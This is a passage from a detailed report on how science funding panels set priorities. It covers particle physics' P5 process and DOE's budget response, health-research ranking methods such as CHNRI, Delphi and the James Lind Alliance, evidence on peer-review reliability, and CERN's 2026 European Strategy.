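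P5 also added a more generous budget scenario of its own, in which it wanted the agencies to expand research and small projects and to start some of the medium-sized projects it had turned down. It listed these options from cheapest to most expensive, without ranking them by priority.

### Why DUNE's upgrades change places

DUNE will send neutrinos from Fermilab to detectors 1,300 km away in South Dakota. If money were no constraint, P5 would start DUNE's second phase with the stronger beam, followed by the third distant detector and then the better detector near the source. In the lower budget scenario, it would build the distant detector first and defer the other two.

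Increasing DUNE's beam power and enlarging its distant detector have much the same effect because both increase exposure, the measure physicists use for the experiment's data. Exposure is detector mass multiplied by beam power and time. The first phase has two 10-kiloton detectors and a beam of at least 1.2 megawatts, so an ideal year of continuous running at 1.2 megawatts would give 20 × 1.2 = 24 units. A 2.1-megawatt beam would raise this to 42 units, a third detector of the same size would raise it to 36, and both together would raise it to 63.

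The beam upgrade is slightly better on this measure, and engineers can finish it sooner. But the extra detector would also help with science that doesn't need the beam, such as studying neutrinos from exploding stars, and P5 thought it more likely to attract foreign funding. If the agencies can afford only one of the two at first, they lose less science by choosing the detector. They can add the beam upgrade later, and P5 would protect the parts that take longest to make. The near detector comes last either way, because it mainly reduces errors that become important only after the other two upgrades have produced enough data.

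### Why a ranked list is not a portfolio

DUNE's upgrades changed places because the panel asked what combination it could afford. The same thing can happen to whole projects. Suppose a panel gives four projects scores for scientific merit, and their costs are as follows:

| Project | Merit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 60 |
| B | 8 | 45 |
| C | 7 | 40 |
| D | 2 | 15 |

Project A has the most merit and slightly more merit per unit of cost than any other project. With a budget of 100, an agency would do best to fund A and C, which use the whole budget and have a total merit of 18. B ranks second but would not be funded, because A and B together cost 105.

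If the budget falls by 15%, to 85, the agency can no longer fund both A and C. The best choice is now B and C, which cost 85 and have a total merit of 15, so the top-ranked project, A, is dropped. An agency that went down the list and funded each project that still fitted would choose A and D instead, for a total merit of only 13.

| Budget | Best set | Merit | Going down the list | Merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
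| 105 | A, B | 19 | A, B | 19 |
| 100 | A, C | 18 | A, C | 18 |
| 85 | B, C | 15 | A, D | 13 |
| 80 | A, D | 13 | A, D | 13 |

If the budget falls a little further, to 80, the agency can no longer afford B and C together. Its best option is now A and D, so A returns to the programme. A project can therefore enter or leave the programme as the budget changes, even though nobody has changed their mind about the science.

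Small errors in cost can have the same effect. If A costs 61 instead of 60, it no longer fits alongside C in a budget of 100, and the best set becomes B, C and D. Independent estimates can therefore keep a panel from choosing the wrong combination.

Agencies usually have more options than this example allows, because they can often delay a project, build part of it or find a foreign partner. Panels also can't measure merit this precisely, and projects may be worth more together than apart, as DUNE's upgrades are. If the agency had already spent half of A's budget when the cut came, finishing A would probably be the better choice. But the basic problem remains for any field with a few large projects. A ranking shows which project the panel prefers, but the agency also needs to know which set of projects the panel would choose at the budget it gets.

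### What decision rules can and can't do

A panel can supply some of that information in advance through decision rules. The simplest rules set an order of cuts, like P5's instruction to defer DUNE's stronger beam before deferring its third distant detector. Rules can also spread cuts across programmes. For budgets between its two scenarios, P5 asked the agencies to proportionally reduce a group of programmes that included small experiments, theory and technology research.

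Other rules depend on events. If the United States fails in its bid to host the dark matter detector, P5 wants it to become a leading partner in one abroad. The panel would consider a second detector if another funder made a large contribution or an experiment detected a hint of dark matter. A rule can also set a cost at which the agency must reconsider a project. According to the National Academies, NASA asked the committee for the 2013 solar and space physics survey to consider such triggers for Solar Probe Plus, a mission to study the Sun up close.

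When a panel can't foresee a choice well enough to write a rule for it, it can say who should decide and when. For the Higgs factory, P5 recommended that a new panel meet later in the decade, once physicists know more about the designs and costs in Europe and Japan, to decide how much the United States should contribute.

All of these rules depend on the panel having roughly anticipated the future. The 2010 astronomy survey was the first in space science instructed to include decision rules, and it set out various decision points and ways out of projects. The National Academies' midterm review found that further constraints on NASA's and NSF's budgets then made it impossible to carry out the full programme. NASA could not afford LISA or IXO on top of higher-priority work, although the survey had ranked both highly. As a result, NASA's ties with its European partners weakened, and Europe soon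 started its own projects.

Surveys don't always plan for low budgets. In 2008, Morse said NASA had suggested that the 2010 survey consider both conservative and optimistic budgets. The 2020 survey used "nominal and optimistic" projections, which would be little help if an agency received less than the nominal amount. A panel may have reason to avoid publishing a plan for a very small budget, since the White House could take it as evidence that the field can manage with less. But without such a plan, agency officials have to decide what to cut themselves.

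Officials can't safely choose a set for a new budget by extending the pattern of the panel's earlier choices. In the invented example, the panel might publish its preferred sets for budgets of 100 and 85. An official who then received 80 would see that the panel had dropped A when the budget fell, and might drop it again. The best remaining set would be B and D, with a total merit of 10, while A and D would have given 13.

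P5's report leaves the agencies with a similar problem if the budget falls below its lower scenario. They know they should finish existing projects first, so the cuts would presumably fall on new ones. If they cut from the bottom of the ranking, they would start with IceCube-Gen2. But if NSF is paying for that project, cancelling it would save the Department of Energy little money. The next candidates are the dark matter detector and the Higgs factory, which P5 had already reduced in the lower scenario. The report does not say how small a share in either would still be worth having.

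The 2010 astronomy panel had proposed handling such cases with an independent standing committee, which would report on progress every year and advise the agencies at decision points. The committee was never fully established. Several Academies committees did parts of its work, but the agencies did not ask any of them for the annual reports.

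## Ranking by survey instead of committee, and how well expert rankings predict results

A committee like P5 suits a field that has to agree on a few expensive projects. Most medical research consists of much smaller studies, and a committee would take years to debate hundreds of them one by one. Health researchers therefore often rank research questions by survey.

### CHNRI: average the experts' answers

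In the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) method, many experts score each research question separately. The World Bank funded its development from 2005, and Igor Rudan of the University of Edinburgh led the work. *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* (Rudan, 2016) cites two reviews that found the method had become the dominant approach in the biomedical literature.

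A small team of managers first decides whose health the research should improve, which disease it should cover, where, how soon, and how much risk to accept. These decisions do much the same job as a panel's charge. The team then asks experts for research questions, merges the duplicates and sends out a list for scoring. In the first 50 published exercises, an average of 48 people scored 86 questions, according to Rudan, Yoshida and colleagues (2017), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*. The five standard criteria are:

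- **Answerability:** can research answer the question?
- **Effectiveness:** would the answer lead to a treatment or policy that works?
- **Deliverability:** could health services deliver it?
- **Burden reduction:** how much illness and death could it prevent?
- **Equity:** would it reduce inequality in health?

For each criterion, an expert answers yes (1), no (0) or unsure (0.5), or leaves a blank if they don't know enough to judge. *Ideometrics*, a recent account of the method, explains how the managers combine the answers:

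Criterion score = 100 × (sum of the answers) ÷ (number of answers that aren't blank)

Priority score = weighted average of the criterion scores

The managers also report how far the experts agree:

Average expert agreement = average, across the criteria, of (number of experts who gave the most common answer) ÷ (number of experts)

Suppose five experts score two invented questions. Question A is how clinics can get existing antibiotics to more children with pneumonia. Question B is whether a new vaccine could prevent infections in newborns. Each cell lists the experts' answers in the same order, with a dash for any left blank.

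| Criterion | Answers for A | Score | Answers for B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerability | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.5 | 90 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0.5 | 50 |
| Effectiveness | 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 70 | 1, 1, 1, 0, – | 75 |
| Deliverability | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.5 | 90 | 1, 1, 0, 0, – | 50 |
| Burden reduction | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 40 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 100 |
| Equity | 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 80 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 60 |

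With equal weights, A has a priority score of (90 + 70 + 90 + 40 + 80) ÷ 5 = 74, and B has 67. Agreement on A is (4 + 3 + 4 + 4 + 3) ÷ 25 = 72%, against 60% on B. If the managers double the weight on burden reduction, A falls to 410 ÷ 6 ≈ 68 and B rises to 435 ÷ 6 ≈ 73, so B ranks first even though no expert has changed an answer. CHNRI's designers wanted people outside the research community to help set these weights, but only 13 of the first 50 exercises involved them.

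The agreement figure helps to explain a middling score. B scored 50 for deliverability because two experts said yes, two said no and one didn't know. If all five had been unsure, the score would still have been 50, but agreement would have been 100% instead of 40%. *Identification of priorities for improvement of medication safety in primary care* explains that the figure can count "don't know" as an answer like any other, so high agreement can mislead when most of the experts didn't know the answer.

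Small differences in rank often mean little. In *Setting global research priorities for child protection in humanitarian action*, the top eight questions scored between 81.7 and 86.3, and only 0.15 points separated third place from fourth. Managers can calculate confidence intervals for the scores, and a funder would be wise to ask for them.

The managers' early decisions also affect the result. Three-quarters of the first 50 exercises looked for benefits within ten years, which favours research on delivering existing treatments. Rudan and colleagues think discovery and development would probably have ranked higher with a horizon of 20 or 30 years and a less devastating disease. The people who reply may not be typical. *Global research priorities to accelerate programming to improve early childhood development* asked 348 experts for questions, and only 74 sent any.

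### Delphi: let the experts reconsider

CHNRI's experts score once, without learning what the others think. In a Delphi study, experts rate a set of statements anonymously, see a summary of the group's ratings and then rate the statements again. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the method in the 1950s. It is now common in health research, and researchers have also used it with AI experts.

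Organisers have no agreed rule for when to stop running survey rounds, according to *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus*. They can stop when the ratings are close together (consensus) or when the ratings have stopped moving (stability). *Developing a set of emergency department performance measures*, a study of care for older people with delirium, used both criteria, with at least three rounds planned and a nine-point scale divided into thirds. The panel had reached consensus if 80% of ratings were in the same third as the median. The ratings were still unstable if the median had moved to a different third since the last round and more than 15% of the participants had moved too.

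Experts on a panel can come to agree without learning anything. Suppose an expert rates a question 3 out of 9, sees that the median is 8 and changes her rating to 7. She may have concluded that the others know something she doesn't, or she may just dislike being the odd one out. The organisers can't tell which from her rating. Anonymity protects her from pressure by any one person, but she may still feel pressure to move towards the median. Organisers add to that pressure if they keep asking until everyone agrees.

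*A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data* therefore stopped its survey when a statistical test found no significant change in ratings between rounds, and only then checked whether the experts agreed. Stable disagreement was an acceptable result. This rule seems better, though a small panel may pass the test only because it has too few ratings to reveal a change. Organisers should also publish the first-round ratings, since the experts gave those before seeing anyone else's.

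### James Lind Alliance: ask patients and clinicians

Researchers write most of the questions in the exercises above, and they may not want to study what patients need. *Commentary on Patient Advocacy and Research Priorities in Olfactory and Gustatory Disorders* describes the James Lind Alliance (JLA), founded in Britain in 2004, as a response to a marked mismatch between the treatments that researchers were testing and those that patients and clinicians wanted tested. The JLA organises partnerships of patients, carers and clinicians, and each partnership usually covers one condition or area of care.

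*What Matters Most*, an Australian exercise on cancer in children and adolescents, followed the standard steps. A steering group surveys people about what they want to know, turns their replies into researchable questions, and checks the literature to make sure nobody has already answered them. A second survey produces a shortlist, and workshop participants agree on the top ten. The method combines surveys with a short deliberation, in which participants can explain why a question matters to them.

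A top ten is easy to publicise, but its cut-off is arbitrary, and the eleventh question may be nearly as good as the tenth. Funders also receive a separate list from each partnership. *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom* collected 515 priorities from 51 partnerships and looked for themes shared by several partnerships. These themes can help a funder combine similar studies, but the lists still don't show whether the top question about one disease is more urgent than the top question about another.

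### Surveys compared with a committee

| | CHNRI | Delphi | JLA | Committee such as P5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low | Low, but experts must reply several times | Moderate: two surveys, a literature check and a workshop | High: long meetings and cost reviews |
| Speed | Six to 22 months in two national exercises | Depends on the number of rounds | Depends on two surveys and a workshop | 13 months for P5 |
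| Transparency | Managers can publish every score | Organisers can publish every round without names | Open methods, but a discussion decides the final list | Published reasons, private deliberation |
| Dependencies between projects | Ignored | Ignored unless a statement mentions them | Workshop can discuss them | Committee can plan around them |
| Fit to a budget | None | None | None | Can build an affordable programme |

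P5's members spent 14 days in closed meetings, or roughly 420 person-days for a panel of 30, not counting town halls and preparation. A CHNRI exercise needs no meetings, but on average each expert has to provide about 430 answers (86 questions × 5 criteria), so they can't think much about each answer.

Surveys aren't always faster than committees. *Setting research priorities to achieve long-term health targets in Iran* describes a six-month exercise in 2017, but the one in *Setting health systems research priorities for Afghanistan* ran from April 2022 to February 2024, longer than P5 needed.

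A bigger weakness is that a survey treats every question as independent. If physicists had scored DUNE's stronger beam and its extra detector separately, they could not have recorded that the two upgrades are worth more together. In health research, too, a trial may be pointless until someone has developed a reliable test for the disease.

The lack of a budget matters less when projects are small. With four large projects, a funder that goes down the list can end up with a poor combination. If each study costs about 1% of the budget, a funder can rank studies by merit per dollar, fund them in order until the money runs out, and fall short of the best combination by at most about one study's worth of merit. But the funder needs to know the costs, which CHNRI's standard criteria leave out. Only 11 of the first 50 exercises added a criterion for low cost.

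### Do experts agree with each other?

Funders have little reason to follow one group of experts' list if another equally qualified group would have produced a very different one. The best evidence on how much experts agree comes from research grants, where several reviewers score the same application.

Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. They calculated reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. The reliability of a single review was 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging the three to five reviews that a typical application received raised it to between 0.50 and 0.65. To reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

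Averaging more independent reviews makes the result more reliable, which favours large surveys. If one review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has reliability kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r). Even if CHNRI's experts were as inconsistent as the least reliable Norwegian reviewers, the average of 48 of them would have a reliability of (48 × 0.18) ÷ (1 + 47 × 0.18) ≈ 0.91. But averaging only reduces errors that differ from person to person. If everyone in a field overrates the same fashionable idea, surveying more of them won't correct the error.

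Reliability can be low even when reviewers disagree only slightly. The Norwegian funder with the lowest reliability also had the smallest disagreements. Its applications got such similar scores that small differences of opinion could reorder them. Some schemes are more reliable. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement among experts reviewing for one of the European Union's research fellowship programmes.

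Committees hope that discussion will improve on averages. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, tested this with four panels made up of 42 experienced US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reviewers. The panels drew on the same 25 cancer research applications and followed NIH's procedures. After discussion, members of each panel agreed more with one another, but the panels agreed less with each other, although the researchers had expected discussion to bring them closer together.

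Carnes and Pier (2017) report agreement among reviewers on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels. Recordings of the meetings suggest this gap arose partly because each panel worked out its own understanding of what a given score meant.

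Four panels in one field are a small sample. NIH also eventually funded every project in the pool, though it had rejected nine of the applications in the version the panels read. The panels therefore saw few clearly bad proposals, and would probably have agreed more if they had seen more of them. Still, the result casts doubt on P5's view that consensus among its members was a sign that physicists in general would support the list. A second P5 might have reached a different consensus.

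Reviewers seem better at spotting weak work than at picking the best. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the top ones. If most applications scored below the funding line, chance would account for some of that gap.

### Do better scores predict better research?

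Reviewers who agree can still be wrong. In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) compared review scores with later results for 102,740 NIH grants funded between 1980 and 2008. They reanalysed data that earlier researchers had used to argue that better scores predict better research, but kept only grants that scored in the top 20%, since NIH now rarely funds anything below that.

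The scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in productivity. If one grant were picked from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could just identify the top 20% and leave the choice among them to a lottery.

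But the average differences weren't trivial. Grants with scores ten percentile points better had about 1.3 more publications and 96 more citations on average, while the median grant produced six publications and about 128 citations. Results vary so much between grants that a score is nearly useless for predicting how any one grant will turn out, but a funder that awards thousands might still gain from using the scores. Fang and colleagues give reasons to think that the link between scores and results is partly spurious. For instance, newer grants tended to have better scores because competition had increased, and papers were attracting more citations by then. Citations are also a crude measure of value, particularly for medical research meant to change treatment.

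### How reviewers treat novel proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues had 142 members of a university's medical faculty evaluate 150 research proposals, for a total of 2,130 evaluations. They assigned reviewers at random, which prevented sympathetic reviewers from choosing the unusual proposals. An increase of one standard deviation in novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points, or about seven places out of 150, which could easily lose it funding in a close competition. The reviewers weren't necessarily mistaken, since novel projects may fail more often, but a funder that wants to take risks should expect reviewers to favor less novel proposals.

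Averaging can add to this effect. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, point out that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. A proposal that half the reviewers love and half reject gets a middling average, well below one that everyone thinks is fairly good. CHNRI also averages scores, so a funder looking for bold ideas could look at questions that some experts scored highly but that had low agreement overall.

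### From single grants to whole fields

Some of these findings probably apply to field-wide rankings. Decadal surveys and P5 rely on the same kinds of experts, who talk until they agree, and both look further ahead than most grant reviewers do.

In other ways, a field-wide panel has an easier job. The NIH figures come from proposals that reviewers had already judged excellent, while a panel starts with a much more varied set and can rule out projects that are unready or unaffordable. P5 turned down nine proposals, most of them for such reasons. Engineers can check cost and readiness against past projects more easily than anyone can check a forecast of scientific discovery. The grant studies therefore cast more doubt on the order of the projects at the top of P5's list than on its decision to leave out immature ones.

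The record of large projects alone can't show whether expert rankings predict results. The link that Fang and colleagues found is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.09. A researcher would need about 1,000 projects with known results to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that weak, and P5 ranked five new projects. Projects that lose also often go unbuilt, so nobody learns what they would have found.

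CHNRI would be easier to test. Its first 50 exercises scored 4,282 questions, enough to detect even a weak link between scores and results if someone traced which questions researchers later studied and what they found.

### Did anyone fund the priorities?

In 2017, CHNRI's designers, Rudan and colleagues, wrote that someone still had to demonstrate that the method had "at least some impact" on funders and researchers. They proposed comparing the amount of research on each priority before and after publication, and interviewing officials at major funders. The World Health Organization commissioned five CHNRI exercises on major causes of child death in 2006, which shows demand for the method but not that anyone paid for the research it recommended.

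*What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?* (Staley, Crowe and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 20 people who knew about 25 partnerships. Thirteen of the interviewees had led a partnership, and only one was a funder. The interviews can help explain why some priorities attract research and others don't, but they can't show what share of priorities were funded.

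The most encouraging follow-up comes from children's emergency medicine. In 2015 a research network in the UK and Ireland published priorities from a two-stage Delphi exercise in which its members proposed 60 questions. According to *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland*, studies at multiple hospitals have since addressed most of the original priorities, and some have helped to change national guidelines. The network built its research agenda around the list, so the people who chose the questions could also organise the studies.

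## How funders turn a ranking into a budget

The physicists on P5 can't organise their own studies the way the emergency doctors did, because only governments can afford the projects they rank. After HEPAP approved the 2023 report, DOE officials had to decide which recommendations to accept, when to start work on them and how much money to request.

### From recommendations to instructions

DOE gave its formal response in May 2024, and Procario (2024) presented it to a meeting of particle physicists in *DOE-HEP Response to P5*. The department fully accepted P5's top priority, which was to finish and run existing projects, but it sent new projects from the ranked list to a HEPAP subpanel on facilities for another review. It also declined to pay towards an upgrade of LHCb, one of the detectors at CERN.

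P5 proposed that one later panel consider the Higgs factory, new accelerator test facilities and the future of Fermilab's accelerators. DOE planned three separate panels instead. This makes each panel's job easier, but none of them could weigh a Higgs factory against an upgrade at Fermilab.

P5 had suggested yearly sums for small experiments, theory, detectors and accelerator research that totaled $135 million, or 11% of the 2024 budget. Procario thought an increase of that size very unlikely. DOE would build up to these levels as current projects finished. It agreed to set up ASTAE, the fund for small experiments, and judged that it could start one new project annually with the $35 million a year P5 had suggested. It planned to begin with dark matter experiments it was already studying. France had offered to host the first of these, TESSERACT, which would cost less than $10 million.

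Officials also use reports to guide the national laboratories. When Japan's particle physics laboratory asked DOE to support a network developing one of the Higgs factory designs, DOE decided that it and its laboratories would only observe. After the 2014 P5 report, DOE had researchers write roadmaps for accelerator technology and then used them when reviewing the laboratories' work, according to Crawford's *DOE Self-Assessment* (2019).

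A large project must then pass a series of approvals called critical decisions. Officials agree that the country needs the project at CD-0, select a design and a cost range at CD-1, fix the official budget and schedule at CD-2, and allow construction at CD-3. CD-4 marks completion. By May 2019, DUNE had partial approval for construction, while the upgrades to two detectors at the Large Hadron Collider had only reached CD-0. Officials can therefore describe a project as under way after agreeing to little more than the need for it.

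The budget request is the last step, and it lags well behind the report. When P5 released its report in May 2014, the fiscal 2015 request was already in Congress and DOE was working on the next one. Crawford therefore dates the report's first effect to fiscal 2016. On the same timetable, fiscal 2026 was the first budget that DOE could prepare from the start using the final 2023 report, and a new administration took office before that request came out.

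### A law that says "should"

Congress endorsed the 2014 plan in the Department of Energy Research and Innovation Act of 2018. The act states the "sense of Congress" that the director of DOE's Office of Science should incorporate the panel's findings and recommendations into the department's planning.

A sense of Congress is a formal opinion. It provides no money, sets no deadline and creates no duty a court could enforce. Congress can write a stronger rule, as it did when it required independent cost evaluations for NASA's decadal surveys. The provision also names the 2014 report, so it gives the 2023 list no special standing.

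It may still have helped DOE officials defend the plan against the White House budget office, but it can't explain why particle physics budgets began to rise, because they had already been rising for more than two years. Crawford gives more credit to the annual appropriations bills and their accompanying committee reports, in which Congress repeatedly praised physicists for producing the plan and carrying it out. Language in a committee report isn't law either, but an agency that ignores it has to ask the same committee for money the following year.

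### How far the 2014 plan got

In 2019, halfway through the plan, HEPAP assessed the plan's progress. *HEPAP Status Evaluation of the Execution of the P5 Report* (Hewett, 2019) sets out the criteria, which included scientific results, international partnerships, and the balance between research, operations and construction. The agencies assessed themselves first, and HEPAP then made its own evaluation.

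HEPAP (2020) concluded that DOE and NSF had closely followed P5's plan and that all of its projects were under way. Construction for DUNE was further along than P5 had envisaged because budgets had been generous. DOE's particle physics budget had grown from $766 million in fiscal 2015 to $980 million in fiscal 2019, and the department was working on almost everything P5 had recommended, including items from the panel's most generous budget scenario.

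HEPAP had a stake in the assessment, because the 2014 report was formally its own and it was judging how well its sponsors had followed its advice. The assessment also came early. DOE described all the projects as on budget and on schedule in 2019, but several then ran years late, presumably partly because of the pandemic.

| Project | DOE's forecast in 2019 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| LZ (dark matter) | First data in 2020 | Operating, with world-leading results in December 2025 |
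| SuperCDMS (dark matter) | First data in 2020 | As of January 2026, due to start late in fiscal 2026 |
| Mu2e (rare muon decays) | First data in 2020 | As of May 2026, still to be completed |
| Rubin Observatory | Full science operations in 2023 | Construction ended in October 2025 |

Two later DOE presentations report the outcomes: Turner (2026), *Office of High-Energy Physics (HEP) Cosmic Frontier Subprogram report to the CAA*, and Rameika (2026), *HEP to DPF*. DESI, the galaxy survey, did better. It saw first light in April 2019, has run since 2021 and, according to Turner, produced the most cited result in particle physics in 2025.

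HEPAP warned mainly about balance, because most of the new money had gone to construction, with no similar increase for research or for running experiments. Crawford listed "research squeezed" among the problems, even though the budget had grown by more than a quarter in four years. Large projects needed more staff time as they grew, running costs rose as experiments opened, and more physicists were competing for grants. Researchers were therefore short of money even before the total budget stopped growing.

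### What DOE has done with the 2023 list

By May 2026, DOE was not going ahead with any of the five ranked new projects as P5 had proposed.

| P5's ranking | DOE's response in May 2024 | DOE's position in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. CMB-S4 | Look for alternatives with NSF | Ended; modest support for existing telescopes |
| 2. DUNE's second phase | Plan the stronger beam; work out with partners who pays for the third detector | No start until the first phase is nearly complete, after 2030–31 |
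| 3. Higgs factory abroad | Keep working on design studies with CERN | Considering how much involvement it can support |
| 4. Next dark matter detector | Invite proposals for early research | Paused, pending a new dark matter strategy |
| 5. IceCube-Gen2 | Not discussed | Not involved |

DOE remains in "complete agreement" with P5's first priority, Rameika reports. Over the next five years, it plans to nearly finish DUNE's first phase and to complete the new accelerator that will feed it, along with upgrades at the Large Hadron Collider. It will keep running the Rubin Observatory and DESI. It doesn't expect to start any new accelerator test facility for six or seven years, and has dropped plans for a near-term panel on the subject.

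Some of this follows P5's advice, since the panel put existing projects first. But DOE has cut back further than the panel advised for a tight budget. Even in the lower of its two budget scenarios, P5 recommended building DUNE's third distant detector and paying for a minority share of a dark matter detector abroad. DOE has postponed the DUNE detector and stopped considering a share in the dark matter detector.

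### How the budget compares with P5's scenarios

In DOE's charts, the lower scenario starts at the President's fiscal 2024 request of $1.226 billion and grows by 2% a year. The table compares that path with DOE's particle physics budget, in millions of dollars. The table excludes a $27 million accelerator programme that DOE has since merged into the total. The 2027 figure is based on the assumption that the programme stays the same size.

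| Fiscal year | Budget | P5's lower scenario | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,200 | 1,226 | −2% |
| 2025 | 1,235 | 1,251 | −1% |
| 2026 | 1,208 | 1,276 | −5% |
| 2027, President's request | 1,093 | 1,301 | −16% |
| 2027, House figure | 1,233 | 1,301 | −5% |

This comparison depends on the starting point. P5's charge based the lower scenario on the fiscal 2023 request, which was smaller (about $1.12 billion). Measured from that request, the 2026 budget and the House figure for 2027 would both be slightly above the lower scenario, and the President's request would be about 10% below it. The budget has therefore been close to the lower scenario or somewhat under it, and has never come near the higher one, which P5 used as its baseline.

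The President's request for fiscal 2026, $1.113 billion including the merged programme, would have made the shortage worse. The House proposed $1.230 billion and the Senate $1.253 billion, and the final figure was $1.235 billion. For fiscal 2027, the House again proposed more than the President, though it set aside $49 million for the underground laboratory in South Dakota and $15 million to modernise the controls of Fermilab's accelerators. The Senate committee released a draft in November, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House*, but Congress still has to agree on a final bill.

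DOE's particle physics office has little control over budget formulation, which Rameika describes as "largely out of our hands except for compliant paperwork".

### Why research takes the cut

The office has some say over how to divide the money. Excluding reserves and the merged programme, the amount available fell by only 2% between fiscal 2025 and 2026. The figures below are rounded and in millions of dollars.

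| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction projects | 423 | 412 | −11 |
| Running facilities | 357 | 374 | +17 |
| Research | 435 | 399 | −36 |
| Total | 1,215 | 1,186 | −29 |

Research lost more money than was cut from the total budget, because operating costs rose. DOE treats construction as non-discretionary, pays for operations next and gives research what is left. The laboratories' research money fell by 15% and university grants by 5%. DOE had not yet assigned another $17 million, some of it intended for the Genesis Mission, the administration's programme for using AI in science. Even if the laboratories received all of it, their research money would be down by 9%.

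P5 had wanted to protect research and let new projects absorb a shortage. But new projects cost very little in their early years. CMB-S4, the top-ranked one, had received $4.5 million for construction in fiscal 2024, so ending it saved almost nothing in the 2026 budget. Stopping or postponing new projects mainly saves money DOE would have spent years later. To cover an immediate shortage, DOE has to cut something it is already paying for, and research grants are easier to cut than a half-built accelerator.

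The President's budget request for 2026 followed the same order but was much harsher. It would have cut funding for research by 30% and for construction by 5%, while raising funding for operating facilities by 3%. Turner shows that funding for research on dark matter, dark energy and related subjects would have fallen from $58 million to $28 million.

DUNE and its new accelerator account for about 90% of the construction money. DOE had planned to spend $865 million on DUNE's construction from 2024 to 2026 but provided $762 million, so some of the cost has moved to later years. DOE now expects to pay $305 million a year from 2027 to 2030 and a final instalment in 2031. Each of the $305 million payments would equal about a quarter of the 2026 budget. Rameika warns that the project can't deliver what it promised for its current total of $3.3 billion, so payments may be higher or last longer.

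A project can still have construction costs after its construction budget ends. The detector upgrades at the Large Hadron Collider will receive their last project funding in fiscal 2027, but they need another $51 million by 2031, mostly for installation. DOE will take that money from the operations budget. It estimates that existing projects and the cost of starting to run them will use all the available money for the next five years.

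### Europe's strategy goes to the governments that pay

At CERN, the ranking and the budget are more directly connected. Its Council, on which the member states sit, both sets the laboratory's budget and approves the European Strategy for Particle Physics. The Council appoints a European Strategy Group to draft each update with input from physicists. The first strategy dates from 2006, and the Council updated it in 2013, 2020 and 2026.

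In its instructions for the latest update, the Council asked for a plan to advance physics "in particular through the realisation of a next collider at CERN". The group had to name a preferred collider and rank alternatives in case the first choice proved infeasible or uncompetitive. It could therefore choose between colliders but could not conclude that Europe should spend the money on something else.

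The group chose the FCC-ee, a Higgs factory in a new 91 km tunnel. Fountas (2026), the Council's president, reports in *Regrouping for success* that the Council voted unanimously in May 2026 to adopt the strategy. The resolution, CERN Council's *The 2026 Update of the European Strategy for Particle Physics* (2026), describes the strategy as a scientific vision and states that it is not a funding decision by the member states. Each project needs a separate vote. The Council asked CERN's management to seek pledges and prepare for a decision on the FCC-ee by 2028.

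CERN still lacks most of the money for the collider, which would cost about 15 billion Swiss francs, according to Superinteressante's *Comitê oficializa planos de construir o maior acelerador de partículas do mundo* (2026). That is roughly ten years of the member states' contributions to CERN, which *Инфографика*, a reader's post on Naked Science, puts at 1.53 billion francs for 2026. CERN needs those contributions to run the laboratory, so it can divert only part of them to the collider.

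Private donors have pledged €860 million, and the European Commission's draft of the next long-term EU budget includes €3 billion. If the EU money survives the budget negotiations, the two would cover about a quarter of the project's €16 billion cost. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *CERN* (2026) reported in October that Germany, CERN's largest contributor, had previously doubted that the project was affordable, and that CERN's director-general, Mark Thomson, had been visiting European capitals to seek support. Some member states have also asked for an analysis of the alternatives, which their finance agencies need before they can approve the project. Fountas writes that management will provide one on paper, but that the Council did not support developing other designs in parallel.

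The strategy's fallback plan covers only a small funding shortfall. Its second choice is a reduced FCC-ee with two experiments instead of four, less power and no study of top quarks, which would cut the cost by about 15%. The group left the remaining options unranked because it didn't know why the FCC-ee might fail. But money is the most likely obstacle, since the group had already judged the collider technically feasible. Leaving the options unranked would be reasonable if the obstacle could be technical. If governments offer 60% of the cost, they can't learn from the strategy which machine physicists would want.

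The Council's decision also affects P5's third-ranked project. In April 2024, the United States signed a statement that it intended to collaborate on the FCC-ee if CERN's members went ahead, but it promised no money. CERN wants pledges by 2028, when DUNE's construction will take about a quarter of DOE's particle physics budget.

Europe's arrangement makes it harder for the people who endorse a plan to blame someone else for not funding it. The CERN Council has also followed through on cheaper recommendations. The 2020 strategy called for a feasibility study of the new collider, and CERN completed the study in 2025. But delegates who vote for a plan still have to persuade their finance ministries to pay for it, much as DOE has to persuade the White House and Congress.

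### Did the panels cause the funding?

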